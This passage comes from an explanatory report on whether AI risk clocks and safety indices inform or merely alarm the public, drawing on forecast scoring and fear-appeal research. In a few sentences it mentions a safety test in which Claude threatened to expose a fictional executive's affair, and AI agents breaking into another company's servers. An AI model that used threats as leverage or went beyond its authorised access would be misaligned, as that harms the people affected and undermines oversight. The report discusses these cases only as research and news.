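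Avalanche services in the Alps use a better symbol, a scale of five danger levels, each with a description of the snow and how easily it might slide. The levels are ordinal, and skiers can use them without knowing their exact chance of dying. An AI clock could work like this if its makers reduced the dial to four or five positions and described each one. The argument from expert judgement supports such a scale, or a plain arrow, much better than it supports choosing between 18 and 19 minutes.

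### Forecasts that people can score

Published forecasts, by contrast, have units, but they vary enormously. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, puts the risk of human extinction from AI above 50 percent within a decade, according to IBTimes UK's *Former Google Engineer Believes AI Could Wipe Out Humanity Within 10 Years* (2026). If the risk is the same every year, that is at least 6.7 percent a year, or about 19 times the yearly risk in Hinton's conditional estimate.

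Other estimates aren't comparable. IMD lists 10 to 15 percent from Dario Amodei and 10 percent from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, but these are for a "civilizational catastrophe", which people might survive, and the list gives no dates. Bremmer (2026) says in the full title of *AI will kill us all. Or it won't* that the answer depends on who you ask and when.

People can score forecasts on questions that resolve sooner, which they can't do with a clock reading such as 18 minutes to midnight. A common method is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, and a lower score is better. Suppose that in January 2026 one forecaster gave a 70 percent chance that an AI model would break into an outside company's systems during a test that year, and another gave 20 percent. It happened, so the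 first gets (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09 and the second gets (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64.

A good record on such questions may not carry over to extinction, which is a very different kind of event. Still, the 19-fold gap between Soares and Hinton is useful because it shows readers how little the experts agree, and a single reading hides it. Daniel Holz, a University of Chicago physicist who works with the Bulletin, welcomed the news that researchers were putting the chance of extinction at about 10 percent, because people could finally discuss these risks worldwide, according to 凤凰网's *距“灭绝”仅85秒！末日时钟专家警告：AI就是这个时代的原子弹* (2026).

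IMD could do the same and keep its clock. It already collects other people's probabilities, so it could ask its own experts for theirs on a few events with clear definitions and dates. It could then print the lowest and highest answers beside the dial.

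## Do clocks and indices inform the public or mainly alarm it?

Clocks probably teach people very little about AI, and there is little evidence that they frighten people. Nobody seems to have directly tested how a clock affects people, so the answer has to come from experiments with similar messages and from how journalists use the readings.

### Awareness and alarm

IMD writes in its FAQ that it designed the clock to “raise awareness, not alarm”. It pitched the clock to mainstream media as well as academic and business publications because it wants to drive public debate, influence policy and reach business leaders. It says it borrowed the format because the Doomsday Clock has been effective in raising awareness of nuclear risks, but it gives no evidence of that effect.

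A warning can both inform and alarm people. Anyone who learns that uncontrolled AI could cause mass casualties ought to be somewhat alarmed, and a warning that alarmed nobody would have failed. It would be fair to criticize a clock for frightening people more than the facts justify, or for frightening them without teaching them any facts.

Wade exaggerated in his TIME essay. He wrote "This is not alarmism", but also that the clock ticks closer to a potential doomsday scenario every day. The clock had never moved when he wrote this, and its time has changed on only four dates since.

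Gizmodo calls such clocks inscrutable. Its article treats the fear of extinction as more hype, which gets people excited about AI and hides the harm it already does. That harm includes fake nude images, the water and electricity that language models use, and the very low pay of people in poor countries who help train the models. Gizmodo is right that outsiders can't see where the minutes come from. But the article makes the clock look more inscrutable than it is by leaving out sophistication, autonomy and execution, which Wade explained in the essay it quotes. It also dismisses language models as “word calculators”, which looks much worse now that such models have broken into other companies' systems.

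*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) offers a simpler explanation for the hype, which is that ChatGPT attracted the interest and investment, and worries about extinction followed. It acknowledges that talk of extinction could distract people if it is very abstract, covers only future systems and explicitly plays down present harms. Wade's essay mostly avoids this problem because it also warns about fake videos and election bots.

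Critics have made related complaints about the Doomsday Clock. New Statesman (2023) objected that a setting of 90 seconds to midnight doesn't galvanise anyone, because the setting suggests it's already too late, and that the yearly announcement terrifies some people for no useful purpose. UnHerd (2024) complained that people take the setting for an objective assessment even though politics and ideology affect it.

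Defenders of the clocks mostly argue for discussing the danger openly. According to 凤凰网, Daniel Holz, a physicist who works with the Bulletin, considers open discussion the first step towards safety. 凤凰网 adds that governments negotiated arms control treaties and inspections only after they had publicly acknowledged the nuclear danger. *Big bang, low bar* disagrees with the editors of Nature, who wrote in 2023 that “fearmongering narratives” about existential risk are not constructive. It argues that the worse a possible disaster would be, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. That is a good reason to discuss extinction, but people can discuss it without a clock or index.

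### No experiment on the clocks themselves

To find out what a clock does to people, researchers would have to show it to one group, keep it from another and compare the two. Nobody seems to have published such an experiment on the Doomsday Clock or on any indicator of AI risk.

There is little research on how people respond to nuclear weapons. *People's Responses to Nuclear Weapons* (Kause, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) looked for studies since the end of the Cold War and kept 256 of 18,505 search results. It found renewed interest but not yet a coherent research community. Psychologists have done little work on what motivates people to campaign against nuclear war, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *The Nuclear Risk Research Gap*. IMD therefore copied a format that had been famous for 77 years, though no one had measured its effects.

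After the Doomsday Clock moved in January 2018, YouGov (2018) asked 4,535 American adults what effect this would have on political figures around the world. No more than 36 percent chose any one answer. The poll recorded people's guesses about politicians, so it doesn't show whether the move affected the politicians or the respondents themselves.

Researchers at Mass General Brigham, an American hospital group, compared the Doomsday Clock's settings with health statistics. Deaths from suicide, substance disorders and accidents tended to be higher when the clock was closer to midnight, according to Psychiatric Times (2026). The researchers call this a first step towards linking the fate of the world with people's health. But they found only a correlation and didn't test whether seeing the clock makes anybody ill.

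### Attention

Interest in a danger fades quickly, even when a major event rather than a press release put it in the news. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Lauriola (2024), in *Apocalypse now or later*, followed a panel of 397 Italians and found that they saw less risk of nuclear war as the news covered it less. Italian searches for “nuclear war” peaked on 24 February, the day of the invasion, then halved by about 13 March, fell to a fifth of the peak by mid-April and returned to roughly their pre-invasion level by July.

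If interest in a war halves in 17 days, interest in a two-minute move of a business school's clock won't last long either. IMD's moves have come months apart, so most people who noticed one will have forgotten it by the next. No large news outlet seems to have covered the March 2026 move. The Bulletin has an advantage because journalists expect its yearly announcement.

### Knowledge

Pictures can teach people how to respond to a danger. Karl and Lytle (2020) gave a diverse national sample of Americans messages, in several formats, about how to prepare for a nuclear attack. People who saw any of the messages were better at recalling the recommended action, and infographics worked best. But those infographics contained advice people could use, whereas someone who remembers “18 minutes” from IMD's clock has learned only how dangerous IMD thinks AI is.

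Some readers come away with the false belief that the Doomsday Clock measures risk. Psychiatric Times says the clock was first set at seven minutes to midnight only because that looked good, but in the same sentence it concludes from the move to 85 seconds that the percentage change in risk is "quite substantial". That percentage is arbitrary because it is calculated from a starting point chosen for its looks. The writer knew the clock's history and still treated the minutes as a measurement, so readers who don't know the history will probably do the same.

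### Worry

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three experiments in 2024 with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. One group saw five headlines, each with its opening lines, about AI as an existential threat to humanity. Other groups saw headlines about AI's present harms or benefits, and a control group saw none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times for consistency.

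The headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of how capable AI is of causing a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and by 0.25 in the third. This is equivalent to about one reader in four raising their rating by one point and the rest not changing theirs. On a ten-point scale, the increase was 0.31, which was no longer statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests.

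A news item about a clock is a lot like one of these headlines, so its effect is probably similar or smaller. It could be smaller because the participants read five alarming items in a row, whereas most people who come across IMD's clock will see it once.

Hoes and Gilardi mainly tested the claim, made by Gizmodo, that people who fear a future catastrophe stop paying attention to present harms. They found no consistent sign of this. In the first study, the existential headlines even raised people's rating of AI's capability to cause present harms, by 0.18 points. One result in the second study favoured the critics, as people who had seen the existential headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, though the difference just missed statistical significance after correction. In the third and largest study, the same rating was 0.11 points higher, a difference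 that could easily be chance.

*Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025), an analysis of survey answers, also provides evidence against the idea that fear of losing control of AI distracts people from its other harms. People who feared that AI might become uncontrollable tended to worry more about misinformation. This is only a correlation, and some people may worry about everything.

Distraction is a separate question for governments. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, points out that Hoes and Gilardi's results don't show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. The review also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential policy agendas can make documented harms less visible. The Bulletin itself has published a similar warning, quoted by Gizmodo, that debates about AI absorb “high-level and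 community attention” and could narrow people's view of biological threats. A voter can worry about both fake videos and extinction, but a ministry with a small AI staff has to choose which to work on. Nobody has tested this version of the distraction argument, though it is the one IMD most needs to answer because it wants to influence policy.

A long argument in person can change people's views more than headlines do. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed the audience before and after an hour-long event at Harvard, where Soares spoke about his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and answered questions. Among the 89 people who completed both surveys, the average estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction or something similarly bad rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. The median rose from 50 to 70 percent, a misleadingly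 large jump because participants chose among broad ranges and the median moved up by only one range.

The audience was self-selected, there was no control group, and one of the two researchers had given the talk. Within that audience, people who had known little about the subject raised their estimates by 12 points on average, and their confidence in those estimates also rose the most. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimates, and two lowered them. The experts may have heard the arguments before, or found the moderator's counterarguments more convincing than the newcomers did.

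If an hour with a committed advocate adds six points, a glance at a clock probably adds very little. A clock would most affect people who know nothing about the subject, who are also the least able to tell whether its reading is reasonable.

### Trust

Warnings about AI might also weaken people's trust in the safeguards against it. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) included a "Doomsday" group of 97 Americans, who read seven or eight pages from three articles. One article described a test in which Anthropic's Claude model threatened to reveal a fictional executive's affair. Another warned that the clock was ticking.

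Afterwards, the participants had a more negative view of AI's effect on society and were less confident that testing can make AI safe. Hou and colleagues report Bayes factors of about 147,000 for the first change and 37 for the second. A Bayes factor compares how well the data fit a change with how well they fit no change, so it measures the strength of the evidence for a change, not the size of the change.

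The result for safety testing is weaker than its Bayes factor alone would indicate. Participants answered different questions about testing before and after they read the articles, always in the same order. If the second set invited more sceptical answers, confidence would have seemed to fall even if the articles had no effect. The study also had no comparison group that read something neutral. The evidence was inconclusive on questions about whether humans might lose control of AI, which is the danger that IMD's clock is about.

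The other 718 participants read neutral explanations of AI, some of which described it with human terms such as "think". This wording made little or no difference to their opinions. Hou and colleagues conclude that the content of a text may matter more than its style. If that also holds for pictures, a clock face alone should have little effect on opinions, because it has hardly any content.

Safety tests have serious weaknesses, so people may be right to lose confidence in them. But that loss of confidence should come from learning what the weaknesses are, which no clock shows.

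### Willingness to act

IMD says its clock makes complex issues "more understandable and actionable". The most relevant research is on fear appeals, messages that try to persuade people by showing what will happen if they ignore the advice. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined 248 samples from 127 articles, totaling 27,372 people.

They measured the effect on attitudes, intentions and behaviour in standard deviations. The last column of the table converts this into the rank that the average person who received the message would have among 100 people who didn't, if their answers follow a bell curve. A rank of 50 means no effect.

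| Fear appeals | Effect | Rank among 100 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All samples | 0.29 | 61 |
| With a statement that the advice is doable or works | 0.43 | 67 |
| Without such a statement | 0.21 | 58 |
| Advice to do something once | 0.43 | 67 |
| Advice to do something repeatedly | 0.21 | 58 |
| University students | 0.34 | 63 |
| General public | 0.14 | 56 |

Tannenbaum and colleagues found no circumstances in which fear appeals backfire, which counts against New Statesman's view that a frightening clock makes people give up. But about four in five of their samples concerned health, where people can usually do something about the danger themselves. Fear appeals also had a small effect on the general public, the audience that IMD wants to reach.

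In 21 samples that allowed a comparison, highly frightening messages worked no better than moderately frightening ones (the difference was −0.05). If the same is true of clocks, moving one from 20 to 18 minutes to midnight won't lead more people to act.

A clock comes with no advice, which is probably its main weakness as a call to action. A smoker who sees a photograph of a diseased lung already knows what to do, but someone who sees 18 minutes to midnight doesn't. Wade asks for kill-switches and an international agency, but most readers of TIME can't provide either. Even the effect of 0.21 for messages without a reassuring statement may therefore be too high an estimate for a clock.

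*Threatening communication*, a stricter rival analysis, includes only the six studies that varied the threat and the usefulness of the advice separately and also measured behaviour. In those studies, the threat changed behaviour only when people had good reason to think the advice would help (an effect of 0.31). By that result, a clock alone would not change behaviour. Six studies aren't many, but the two analyses agree that a warning works better with advice that people believe will help.

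Attitudes are also easier to change than behaviour. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviewed 54 articles and found that fear appeals generally improved attitudes and intentions. Only one study measured behaviour, and in that study the frightening version of a flipchart made no difference to how many people got a tetanus vaccine. Hoes and Gilardi gave participants a chance to sign a petition for responsible AI development, but the main text of their article doesn't report how many signed.

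All of these studies tested ordinary people. IMD also wants to reach ministers and executives, who could act on a warning about AI, but there is no comparable evidence about them. Company grades have at least coincided with some changes in what companies publish, but no one has shown a similar link for a clock.

### What the press passes on

When the clock launched in September 2024, IMD's news story called its reading a “symbolic representation”. An article in Electronics Media opens with the much more alarming claim that AI outside human control “threatens to destabilize the world” without effective international regulation. That claim comes from IMD's press release, which the article reprints. InfoKomputer and VOI informed readers better by reporting Wade's four phases of risk, which IMD's page for the clock leaves out.

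Coverage of the March 2026 move shows how easily writers can misreport the numbers. Intelligibberish's *The AI Safety Clock* (2026), published on a little-known website, dates the launch to early 2025 instead of September 2024. It also says the clock went from 29 minutes to 18 in twelve months and lost "nine minutes in a year", although the difference is 11. The nine-minute figure comes from IMD's September 2025 announcement, when the clock had reached 20. The article also describes the clock as "screaming" that something fundamental has changed.

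A week later, the same site published Intelligibberish's *AI Safety Clock Hits 18 Minutes to Midnight* (2026), which gives the three dimensions and several of IMD's reasons correctly, so a short article can pass on more than the minutes. But the earlier mistakes make no difference to what a reader would do. Nobody makes plans based on IMD's minutes, so nobody is likely to notice when they don't add up, whereas readers would quickly complain if a newspaper misreported an interest rate by two points.

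eWEEK's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) treated the company grades of July 2026 more carefully. The headline is discouraging, but the three-minute article covers the six domains, the seven experts and the date when the Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence. It explains that the grades don't certify that any model is safe and don't come from an independent audit. It also advises companies that buy AI to ask for current test results and for procedures in case something goes wrong, and usable advice of this kind makes fear appeals more effective.

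eWEEK leaves out something important, that the institute campaigns for binding rules on AI. It is also a trade publication with professional readers, and these few articles can't stand for all coverage. But part of the difference comes from what the publishers provide. The institute publishes its indicators and its cut-off date, so eWEEK could report them. A journalist who wanted to explain why IMD chose 18 minutes instead of 19 would have found nothing to quote.

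### A clock with no time on it

In September 2026, Audrey Tang, formerly Taiwan's digital minister, published an essay titled *There is still time to reset the AI Doomsday Clock*. The clock appears only in the title, and Tang doesn't say what time it shows, mention IMD or the Bulletin, or explain what midnight would stand for.

Tang's essay works well without clocks or indices. It describes how OpenAI's agents broke into another company's servers, reports what researchers at Anthropic believe, and argues that voluntary promises won't hold because whoever stops first falls behind. Its main comparison is with the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that phased out the chemicals destroying the ozone layer. Tang writes that companies delayed until the treaty set a date and investors forced managers to switch refrigerants.

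Tang also gives readers something to do. They can use small models that run on a phone for everyday tasks, stay free to switch between models, and make sure that more than one person is present where AI works, so that anyone who notices a problem can call a halt. These steps are easy to follow, but it's less clear that they would help much against the danger Tang describes, since a company could lose control of its most powerful model whichever model people use for everyday tasks. Tang answers that consumers could choose a fridge that didn't harm the ozone layer even before the treaty existed.

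The title describes the clock going back, which IMD's clock has never done. According to New Statesman, the metaphor fails here because real clocks run only forward and people hardly know what a backward jump means. Tang's readers seem not to have been confused, though neither of the two quoted here mentioned the clock. One wrote in the comments about trying not to let the worry “paralyze me”, while another thanked Tang for “rational optimism” and suggested the United Nations declaration on human cloning as another example of successful cooperation.
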